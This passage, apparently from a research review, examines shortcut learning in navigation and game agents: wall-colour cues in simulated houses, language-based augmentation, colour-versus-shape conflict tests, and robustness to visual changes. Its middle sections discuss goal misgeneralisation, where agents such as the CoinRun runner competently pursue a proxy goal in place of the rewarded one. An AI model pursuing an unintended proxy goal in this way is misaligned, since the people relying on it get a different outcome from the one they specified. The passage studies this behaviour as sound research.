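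The nondeceptive episodes could also be long because the agent gets lost more easily in those houses. They never contain the target room's old colour, so they have at most two wall colours, and some have only one. An agent that tells rooms apart by their paint would find it harder to keep track of where it has been, and would wander for longer. But this does not explain why the agent succeeded less often in the deceptive houses, which have at least as many colours. The shortcut account explains both the lower success rate and the shorter episodes there.

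A more direct test would record which room the agent entered first and where it stopped. The simulator has this information, but the study's four scores (success, SPL, final distance to the target and episode length) do not include it. Hoftijzer and colleagues present their explanation of the short episodes as a conjecture, and their example routes come from only two starting positions.

### What the image encoder makes easy to learn

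CLIP is frozen, so the link between kitchens and red walls must have formed in the layers after it. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, a longer journal version of the study, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) removed the navigation task to examine how easily such a link forms.

The agent was placed at random positions in one house, and 200 images were saved for every combination of room type and wall colour. CLIP turned each image into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then learned to name the room from these numbers, using only the 600 images with the training colours. The test images showed the other six combinations, such as green kitchens and red bedrooms.

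A random guess would be right a third of the time. On images that showed furniture or other informative objects, the network was right 16.8% of the time. It classified 94.2% of the green kitchens as bedrooms. On images of bare walls, floors and ceilings, it was never right. Accuracy can fall below chance because every test image pairs the room with a colour that belonged to a different room in training, so a rule based only on colour always gives the wrong answer.

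The score for bare surfaces is unsurprising, since those images show little besides colour. The score for images with objects is better evidence that the network relied on colour, because a fridge or a sofa could have identified the room but had little effect on the network's answers. CLIP may still have registered these objects, but colour alone was enough to identify every room in the training images, so the network could learn the task without using furniture. The same network trained on kitchens of all three colours might have recognised them well.

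The navigation agent had a similar choice of cues. Every fridge in its training houses was the same model, so the fridge's appearance was as reliable a cue as the wall colour. But red walls fill much of the image as soon as the agent looks through the kitchen door, while the fridge may be out of view. The reward also includes points for getting closer to the target, so a cue that is visible from a distance helps the agent earn reward earlier.

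### Altering the colour with words

The obvious remedy is to train in houses with randomly coloured walls, but repainting is difficult when the simulator's scenes are scans of real buildings. Hoftijzer and colleagues instead altered CLIP's output during training, a method they call language-based augmentation. It relies on CLIP turning images and captions into lists of numbers of the same length, with similar lists for an image and a caption that match.

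They passed CLIP three captions: "a photo of a red wall", "a photo of a green wall" and "a photo of a blue wall". Call the results $T_{\text{red}}$, $T_{\text{green}}$ and $T_{\text{blue}}$. Subtracting one from another removes most of what the captions have in common and leaves roughly the difference between the colours. If $I$ is CLIP's output for the current camera image, the agent receives

$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

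where $i$ and $j$ are two different colours and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Three colours give six ordered pairs, and the method picks one at random at every step. It then rescales the numbers so that none of them dominates training.

A toy version with four numbers shows the effect. Let the numbers stand for red, green, blue and "fridge", so that a red kitchen with a fridge is (1, 0, 0, 1). With $\alpha = 1$, adding "green minus red", which is (−1, 1, 0, 0), gives (0, 1, 0, 1), a green kitchen with a fridge. The wall has changed colour and the fridge is still there. (CLIP's real numbers do not have such tidy meanings.)

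However, the method doesn't take the wall's colour into account. For a red kitchen, only two of the six pairs subtract red. Adding "blue minus green" to the same kitchen gives (1, −1, 1, 1), which doesn't correspond to any real wall. In effect, the method adds noise to the part of CLIP's output that distinguishes the three colours. The noise stays within one plane of the 1,024-dimensional space, because all six differences lie in that plane. This makes wall colour a less reliable guide and encourages the recurrent network to rely more on other features.

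The six differences also add up to zero, so a network with memory could in principle recover some of the original colour by averaging its input over many steps. This may be one reason the method does not remove the dependence entirely.

Hoftijzer and colleagues tested the method in the agent's open-world variant, which passes CLIP's image output straight to the recurrent network, so the altered output can replace the original. This variant performs worse than the closed-world one even with the training colours.

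| Open-world agent | Success, training colours | Success, target's room repainted | SPL, training colours | SPL, target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 45% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| With augmentation | 39% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The paper's abstract gives these results as drops of 69% without augmentation and 23% with it. These are relative drops, equivalent to 31 and 9 percentage points. Augmentation added little training time (90 GPU-hours instead of 88), but it lowered the success rate in houses with the training colours by 6 points. In the repainted houses, the augmented agent succeeded in 30% of episodes, the same rate as the closed-world agent achieved without any augmentation.

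When Hoftijzer and colleagues altered CLIP's output for the room classifier's training images in the same way, the classifier's accuracy on the new combinations with objects in view also rose, from 17% to 50%. It still mistook 77% of the green kitchens for bedrooms. On bare surfaces, where an unbiased classifier would guess evenly between the three rooms, it now classified nearly all the red and blue rooms as kitchens.

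These results show that the method can weaken a bias the designer already knows about. The three captions name exactly the colours that change in the test, and a designer who had not noticed that all the kitchens were red would not have known which captions to write. Hoftijzer and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ to 50 for this dataset and bias. They did not compare the method with randomly coloured walls in the simulator, which they acknowledge may well be enough for a bias this simple.

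### How far the result reaches

The study reports one set of results for each agent and mentions no repeated training seeds. This matters most for the comparison between the agents with and without augmentation. If success rates in the repainted houses varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two single agents would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, close to the observed difference of 16. Variation between seeds can be much larger. In one house of *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, five seeds of an agent with a frozen encoder averaged 27% success after all the visual changes, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

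The finding that the agents depend on wall colour is more secure because it rests on comparing each agent with itself, and two separately trained variants lost 38 and 31 points. More seeds would probably change the size of the loss but are unlikely to eliminate it.

Hoftijzer and colleagues did not train agents in houses where every colour was equally common in every room, so they could not directly check that the red kitchens caused the dependence, and they had no ceiling for performance in the repainted houses. The augmented agent provides a rough substitute for that ceiling by showing that an open-world agent can reach at least 30% there. At least 16 of the 31 points that the ordinary agent lost are therefore due to its training rather than to the repainted houses being harder.

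Twenty training houses are few compared with the 10,000 that ProcTHOR offers, and Hoftijzer and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents with deliberately restricted training data. More houses would make floor plans harder to memorise, but they would not weaken the colour shortcut if every kitchen still had red walls.

The perfect correlation is probably the more important restriction. An agent that looks for red walls always finds the kitchen in these training houses. If one kitchen in ten were green, the agent would sometimes miss the reward by following this rule, and training would give it some incentive to learn other features that kitchens share. The study has no intermediate conditions, so it does not show how strong the correlation must be before an agent relies on it.

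Using one asset per object type could bias the result in either direction. With many different fridges, a fridge's appearance would be a less dependable cue, and the agent might rely on wall colour even more. But it might also learn a broader idea of what a fridge looks like and recognise one in a kitchen of any colour.

Hoftijzer and colleagues chose wall colour as a simple stand-in for biases that a designer might overlook. For example, ProcTHOR always places some small objects on larger ones, so an agent might learn to look for a pen only on desks and miss one on the living-room floor. Wall colour is an unusually easy cue because it fills much of the image and is visible from the doorway, so an agent that follows it this readily may not learn a link between pens and desks as strongly.

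## Games in which two cues agree in training and conflict in the test

In Hoftijzer and colleagues' deceptive colour schemes, the wall colour conflicted with the fridge's real location, but none of their four scores measured which room the agent entered first. Conflict tests in simple video games make the agent's choice easier to observe.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates every level, and typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels. The agents were neural networks without memory whose input was the pixels on the screen. These agents are small by current standards, but later researchers have built on the test designs and re-examined one of them closely.

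### The coin at the right-hand end

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. In the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

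Moving the coin changes both what the screen shows and where the agent earns its reward, so a lower score could simply mean that the new coins were harder to reach. The agent's route is better evidence, because an agent that can cross the whole level is unlikely to have missed the coin for lack of skill.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts competently in a new setting, but it scores badly because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would be enough for it to succeed. Both definitions use "goal" to describe behaviour, and neither requires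 the agent to represent a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues also formalised the distinction. They compared the probability of the agent's route under two mixtures: one of agents that each seek some goal, and one of fixed rules that react to whatever is in front of the agent. If the first probability was higher and the reward was low, the case counted as goal misgeneralisation. In a test on constructed routes through a 20 by 20 grid, a route straight to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 7% for a route that was mostly random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they judged behaviour in the games by observation.

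An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. The real agents missed the coin less often than an agent ignoring it would, even when it had always been at the right-hand end in training. They mostly followed position, but the coin had some influence on them.

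The right-hand end also combines two cues, a direction and a wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so it was following the direction, not looking for the wall. By contrast, the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned to give its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to these estimates.

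### How much conflict in training is enough

Unlike Hoftijzer and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues also tested a cue that was slightly unreliable in training. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further. Random placement in 2% of levels changed what most agents learned, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its reward in training.

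The 2% figure does not hold in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the cues conflicted. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of such levels both when the misleading cue was a corner that usually held the cheese and in a task with keys and chests, where the misleading goal was to collect keys. When the cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, if conflicts are rare enough, a policy that ignores them can still be close to optimal in training. Whether an agent learns such a policy depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

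Langosco and colleagues saw similar persistence in their cheese maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at a random place within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

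### A yellow gem or a red line

In the coin and cheese games, the conflicting cues are a place and an object. Langosco and colleagues designed another maze test in which the cues are an object's colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

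The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach it. The standard error is about 3 points, so the random choice of mazes cannot explain the result. The preference counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines rather than yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found several differences between the two test objects besides which property each shares with the training goal. The test appears to isolate a single difference because the objects are in the same maze at the same time and each shares exactly one property with the goal.

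The most serious problem was visibility. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide and 25 high, each square ends up 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half of the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent cannot choose a line that is missing from its image, and under Shah and colleagues' definition, failing to choose it would not be goal misgeneralisation.

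The table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It shows how often an agent would reach the gem if the two objects vanished independently and the agent went to whichever object it could see, ending up at each equally often when it could see neither.

| Agent's preference when both objects are visible | Share of mazes in which it reaches the gem |
|---|---|
| Always the line | 45% |
| None | 65% |
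| Always the gem | 85% |

A strong preference for shape could therefore look like almost no preference. The observed 89% is still at the top of the range, so poor visibility probably did not create this agent's preference for the gem. But poor visibility would make the test a bad way to compare agents or measure the strength of a preference.

The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. If anything, both flaws would have made the gem less attractive to an agent looking for yellow.

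If one object blocks the only path to the other, the agent has to touch it whatever its preference. Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes in which the line blocked the way to the gem, but they do not mention excluding those in which the gem blocked the way to the line. Any such mazes left in the test would have added to the gem's total.

### Repairs and accidental contact

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test to remove these differences. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue values set to either zero or its maximum. They used only mazes of 5 by 5 squares, in which both shapes are clearly visible in the agent's image, and changed the maze generator so that it made no dead ends. In the test, reaching either object ended the episode. The small mazes also reduced the time to train one agent from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 minutes, so they could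 train more than 1,000 agents.

Removing dead ends prevents forced contact but not accidental contact, since the other object may lie on the shortest route. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of episodes. An agent that always heads for one object should therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes.

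The raw scores need to be read on this scale. If an agent heads for the gem in a share $q$ of episodes and for the line in the rest, and touches the wrong object first 20% of the time, it reaches the gem first in a share

$$x = 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

of episodes. A score of 74% then means that the agent headed for the gem in 90% of episodes, and a score of 20% means that it never did. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent was avoiding the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw such scores in some agents trained on a red line and suggest that these agents may have treated blue and green lines as walls.

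They also recorded the length of each episode, to separate preference from competence. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. An even split between the objects is therefore weak evidence about an agent's preference if the agent took 90 steps to reach one.

### One hundred agents that differ only in their seed

The first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in the repaired mazes preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent had. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the training seed, and tested each one in the same 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference.

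The results changed when the line in the test was green instead of red. Many agents now preferred the green line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had simply valued colour above shape, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one, since neither is yellow.

The explanation lies in how a digital image stores colour. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line in the red channel or the green channel, and the reward does not favour either. The choice of channel affects which objects stand out in the test:

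| Channel the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both stand out | Only the gem stands out |
| Green | Only the gem stands out | Both stand out |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents relying on the green channel chose the green line over the gem, while those relying on the red channel chose the gem. By the same reasoning, an agent that relies on the green channel should choose the gem over a red line. The same agent would then appear to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other.

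However, colour channels alone cannot explain every choice. An agent that responded only to brightness in the green channel would not prefer a green line to a yellow gem that was equally bright in that channel. Many agents did prefer the line, so shape, or something related to it such as the number of bright pixels, probably mattered when both objects stood out.

The maze backgrounds also affected the results. Procgen's background textures contain more of some colours than others, which makes objects easier to see in some colour channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference.

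They used this choice to test the channel explanation. An agent that relies on the green channel should choose a green line over a red one, and also a yellow gem over a red line. A regression across the 100 agents confirmed that the two preferences go together, with the choice between lines accounting for 56% of the variation in the choice between gem and line ($R^2 = 0.56$). Most of the rest cannot be sampling error, because each agent's score comes from 1,000 mazes and has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. The relationship may not be linear, or the agents may also differ in how much they use shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which would make sense if it had learned the shape and also favoured green.

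Another result counts against a purely channel-based explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so only the red channel carried information about the line. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because both stand out in that channel and only the line has the right shape. But the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps some agents avoided the yellow line because of its green component, as others seemed to avoid green lines.

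Finally, they trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave them 11 different choices. Only one agent was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a sample of 100 agents would have only about an 18% chance of including one. Some of the other oddities they list probably arose by chance, since they searched through so many results. For example, they consider one agent's circular preferences between three colours almost certainly a statistical artefact.

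### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied many copies of a few agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead trained agents on many different goals, with one seed for each course of training. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares, and each object filled a 16-by-16-pixel cell in the agent's image. The 12 training goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings, each in black, red or blue.

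Twelve agents learned to reach one goal each, and 96 learned one goal and then another. A further 190 trained with distractors, which were objects that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested all 298 agents on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The objects included a new colour for the goals (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

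They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object an Elo score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

An object that scores 100 points higher than another should be chosen over it 64% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, excluding those in which the two objects' choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

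This is a high figure for objects that mostly played no part in the agent's training. An agent's choices between some objects predict its choices between others, but the figure does not show that training predicts those choices, because the scores come from the agent's own test behaviour. Accidental contact probably had little effect on the figure, because it would move choice rates towards 50% but seldom change which object the agent chose more often.

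Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It describes each object by its colour and shape and simulates how training raises the value of these features. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers. The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, or 79% when the comparison left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The fitted numbers also give each feature a strength, which reflects how much training on it affects later choices:

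| Shape | Strength | Colour | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 | Blue | 4.8 |
| Ring | 6.1 | Red | 4.5 |
| Plus | 6.1 | Green (never a training goal) | 2.8 |
| Diamond | 3.5 | Black | 1.6 |
| Circle (test only) | 2.8 | | |
| Hollow diamond (test only) | 1.4 | | |

Shape generally guided choices more than colour did, but the ranges overlap: red and blue are stronger than the diamond. The full model also includes interactions between features. Let $\phi_g$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the training goal's colour and shape, $\phi_x$ the same list for another object, and $K$ the fitted table of feature strengths and interactions. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, the other object's value as a share of the goal's is

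$$\frac{\phi_x \cdot K \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot K \phi_g}$$

For an agent trained on a red cross, this gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring only 25%, so the agent should clearly prefer the blue cross. For an agent trained on a red diamond, a blue diamond gets 42% and a red ring 47%, so the agent should slightly prefer the red ring. The real agents differed in the same direction. The one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and responded only weakly to diamonds.

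### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

The original maze agent chose colour over shape, while Brown and Young's agents usually chose shape over colour. The objects' colours probably explain part of this difference. Yellow shares one colour channel with red and another with green, so a red or green line partially matches the colour of a yellow one. Brown and Young used red, green and blue, which each use a single separate channel, so none of them partially matches another.

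The colour of the maze walls also affects the results. The walls in Brown and Young's maze are black, so an agent trained on a black goal has to use shape to tell the goal from a wall. This lowers the average strength of colour for a reason that has little to do with colours in general. If the walls had been red, red would probably have been the weakest colour.

Brown and Young point out that their result agrees with earlier work on image classifiers, but those classifiers were trained differently. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on ImageNet matched objects by shape more than by colour. ImageNet's categories are mostly kinds of object, which shape often identifies better than colour does. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained small networks on artificial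 objects whose names depended only on shape, and the networks learned to favour shape. When the names depended on colour instead, networks learned to favour colour and needed less data.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) provide a closer comparison in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained classifiers on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the answer equally well, as colour and shape do for a maze agent with a single goal. They then tested the classifiers on images in which these cues conflicted. All three types of network relied on colour far more than on the other cues, with little variation over ten random initialisations. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour cues with a short description, and colour is simpler to describe than shape.

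Their result fits the original maze agent better than it fits Brown and Young's agents. One possible reason is that shape was unusually easy to recognise in Brown and Young's mazes. Every cross was the same 16 by 16 picture, aligned to the same grid, so the network could learn it as a fixed pattern. An object seen from many angles and distances, like a fridge in a simulated house, would be harder to recognise by shape. This is a guess, since neither study varied how consistently the shapes appeared.

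The order of training can also change the preference. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small image classifier had to name shapes whose texture usually matched the answer. After normal training, it correctly named the shape in only 6% of images where shape and texture conflicted. When training began with random textures, it was right on 81% of the conflicting images, and its accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same. Brown and Young saw a related effect in an agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

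### The agent, the assets or the seed

A single trained agent's preference between two particular objects is real and measurable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's scores from 1,000 mazes are precise, and Brown and Young's consistency check suggests that such choices are part of a wider pattern. Describing the result as a preference for colour over shape is harder to justify, because that is a claim about objects the agent has not encountered.

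Ritter and colleagues' results show most clearly how much the choice of objects matters. They trained 15 networks that differed only in their seed and tested them on two sets of images. The networks matched by shape 63% of the time on average on one set and 96% on the other. The standard deviations between seeds were 5 and 4 points respectively, so changing the test images had a much larger effect than changing the seed. The seed mattered more in the mazes with yellow lines, where agents with the same training made opposite choices between a green line and a yellow gem. Seeds probably matter most when two cues are about equally easy to learn, as the red and green channels are for a yellow line, because small differences early in training can then determine which one the agent learns.

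A single agent's choice between a gem and a line is therefore weak evidence about a training method. Brown and Young's conclusion about shape is stronger because it averages over many agents and objects. But with one seed for each course of training, they cannot tell how much of the difference between any two agents comes from their goals. They argue that the symmetries between their many training goals serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for estimating the average strength of a feature, but less reasonable for comparing one agent trained on a red cross with another trained on a red diamond.

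An experiment that varied both the training goal and the seed would be feasible. Training each of Brown and Young's 12 single-goal agents with 100 seeds would produce 1,200 agents and take about 800 GPU-hours if each needed 40 minutes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. Testing all of them on the 276 pairs would show how much of the variation comes from the training goal, the test objects and the seed.

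## Changing one visual factor in an otherwise fixed scene

A conflict test shows which of two cues an agent follows. But an agent can also depend on properties that nobody planted as cues, such as the lighting or the pattern of the floor. Two studies from 2026 measured this dependence by changing one visual factor at a time in a scene where an agent had trained. One used furnished houses and the other a simple platform game.

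### Five houses and their altered copies

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao chose five ProcTHOR houses with 128 to 681 reachable floor positions. Each agent trained in one house, with the same target object in the same position every time. The target was a bed in three houses, a fridge in the fourth and a television in the fifth. An episode succeeded as soon as the object was visible and within 1.5 metres, and failed after 200 steps. The agent didn't have to issue a stop command, which made the task easier than standard ObjectNav.

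The researchers then made copies of each house that differ from it in one of six factors:

- the surface materials of the walls, floors and ceilings
- the lighting
- the sky, which also tints the light indoors
- the assets used for objects other than the goal
- the asset used for the goal (in the four houses where a replacement with the same footprint existed)
- clutter, meaning two to eight small objects placed on existing furniture and other surfaces

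Every copy had to pass the three simulator checks described earlier, on the reachable floor, the starting positions and the number of goal objects. The researchers loaded the simulator three times and ran the checks each time, in case it did not always build the house identically. They loaded a few extra houses, used in a follow-up test of the goal object, only once. The 25 fixed test starts all come from the fifth of the floor positions that the agents never started from in training.

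The experiment used eight types of agent. The standard one, PPO, is named after its learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and learns to process images from scratch. PPO+Aug is the same agent trained with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Three others combine PPO with a frozen image encoder: I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2. The other three are the two model-learning agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and a version of TD-MPC2 with the frozen DINOv2 encoder. Training each type with five seeds in each of five houses produced 200 agents, each trained for 300,000 steps.

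### Which changes cost the most

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes after each change. Each figure averages over the houses and seeds.

| Agent | No change | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 86 | 58 | 59 | 29 |
| PPO+Aug | 93 | 93 | 93 | 87 | 88 | 78 | 59 | 34 |
| PPO+I-JEPA | 89 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 84 | 82 | 53 | 38 |
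| PPO+MAE | 92 | 92 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 47 | 25 |
| PPO+DINOv2 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 72 | 66 |
| DreamerV3 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 89 | 98 | 71 | 66 |
| TD-MPC2 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 98 | 98 | 75 | 53 |
| TD-MPC2+DINOv2 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 89 | 81 |
| **Average** | **94** | **94** | **92** | **89** | **90** | **86** | **66** | **49** |

New surfaces lowered average success by 28 points, far more than any other change, and clutter had no effect. New surfaces still had the largest effect when any single house was left out, lowering success by between 21 and 33 points, while no other change lowered it by more than 10.

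Five of the 25 DreamerV3 agents never learned the task in their training house. Srivastava and colleagues left them out of the single-change results, because the performance of an agent that already fails in the original house can't drop much in a changed copy. The last column includes them.

PPO was the only agent type whose success fell as much with a new goal object as with new surfaces. It dropped from 94% to 58% when a different model of the same object replaced the bed, fridge or television. PPO+Aug, the other agent with no pretraining and no learned model of the environment, fell to 78%, while the remaining six types stayed at 82% or above. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the surfaces, lighting, sky and other objects had already changed. When the goal changed as well, PPO fell from 37% to 17% and PPO+Aug from 38% to 23%, while the other types fell by at most 9 points.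 PPO seems to have learned to find one particular model of each goal object.

Comparisons between agent types are less reliable than comparisons between houses. Each agent faces the same starts before and after a change, so its drop in performance needs no further control. But TD-MPC2+DINOv2 differs from PPO+DINOv2 in its learning algorithm and number of trained parameters, and from TD-MPC2 in its encoder, image resolution and number of frames. Its high scores therefore can't be credited to planning or to the encoder alone. Only two comparisons isolate a single difference: PPO with and without augmentation, and I-JEPA against MAE, which share an architecture but differ in how they were pretrained.

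The augmentation comparison also depends on when training stops. After 150,000 steps, PPO+Aug led PPO by 20 points in houses where everything except clutter had changed. After 300,000 steps, it led by only 6. PPO+Aug's success rate had risen from 84% to 93% in the training house but fallen from 47% to 35% in the changed houses. More practice in one house apparently made the agent more dependent on how that house looked.

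### Measuring the change in the image

An agent might simply do worse the more its images change. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues measured the image change without using any agent. They collected the views from the 25 starts, counted how many pixels had each brightness value from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and compared the counts for the original house and its copy. Let $F_A(k)$ be the share of pixels in the original house with a value of at most $k$, and $F_B(k)$ the same share in the copy. The colour shift is

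$$W_1 = \sum_{k=0}^{254} \left| F_A(k) - F_B(k) \right|$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average number of grey levels by which pixel values must move to turn one image's counts of pixel values into another's. If every pixel becomes 5 levels brighter, the distance is 5. The measure ignores position, so if two pixels with values of 100 and 200 trade places, the distance is zero. A second measure, the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels in matching views, would be 100 over those two pixels.

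| Change | Average colour shift (grey levels) | PPO's loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal object | 0.8 | 36 |
| Clutter | 0.9 | 1 |
| Other objects | 2.1 | 8 |
| Sky | 5.4 | 19 |
| Lighting | 5.6 | 1 |
| Surfaces | 27.6 | 35 |

A new goal object barely altered the colours but reduced PPO's performance as much as repainting the whole house. Changing the sky and changing the lighting shifted the colours by about the same amount, but only the new sky reduced performance much. New lighting made the views brighter or darker throughout, while a new sky altered the balance between colours. In one house, the new sky shifted the red channel by 17.5 levels and the blue channel by only 2.9. PPO+Aug, which had trained with random hues, performed better than PPO under the new sky.

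Across all 69 changed houses, including those with several changes, the rank correlation between colour shift and average loss is 0.73. Most of this correlation comes from the contrast between repainted houses and the rest, so it is only limited evidence that bigger changes do more harm. The correlation is 0.37 among houses with their original surfaces and 0.11 among repainted houses. The pixel-by-pixel measure correlates more strongly with loss (0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints), probably because it keeps some information about where the image changed.

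Testing an image classifier is not a reliable substitute for testing the navigation agent. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested agents in the same unfamiliar apartments with clean and degraded camera images. They also measured how accurately the agents' image encoder network classified photographs under the same kinds of degradation. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 58% with a cracked lens and to 8% with speckle noise, but they found that the corruptions affected navigation differently from classification. *NavTrust* (2026) extends such tests to corrupted depth readings and written instructions. These benchmarks degrade the agent's inputs but leave the furniture and walls unchanged.

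### When several changes come together

PPO's losses from the separate changes add up to 94 points: 35 from surfaces, 19 from the sky, 1 each from lighting and clutter, and about 38 from objects. The objects figure follows from the reported total and treats the goal and the other objects as one change. PPO loses only 64 points when all the changes are made together, so the interaction is −64 − (−94) = +30 points. TD-MPC2's separate losses add up to 34 points and its combined loss is 45, so its interaction is −11 points.

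PPO's interaction was hard to avoid. It started at 94%, so if the losses had added up it would have ended at exactly zero. A different baseline is to assume that each change leaves the same fraction of successes whatever else has changed, as it would if the changes caused failures independently. For PPO, this predicts a success rate of

$$0.94 \times \frac{0.59}{0.94} \times \frac{0.56}{0.94} \times \frac{0.75}{0.94} \times \frac{0.93}{0.94} \times \frac{0.93}{0.94} \approx 0.27$$

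The fractions are for surfaces, objects, sky, lighting and clutter. The same calculation for TD-MPC2 gives 68%.

| | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no change | 94% | 99% |
| Predicted success if losses add up | 0% | 65% |
| Predicted success if fractions multiply | 27% | 68% |
| Observed success with all changes | 29% | 53% |

PPO's large interaction almost disappears when we multiply fractions. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. TD-MPC2 does worse than either prediction, so its interaction is better evidence that the changes make each other worse. However, that interaction is only about two standard errors from zero if the seed averages are the sample, and both calculations average over very different houses.

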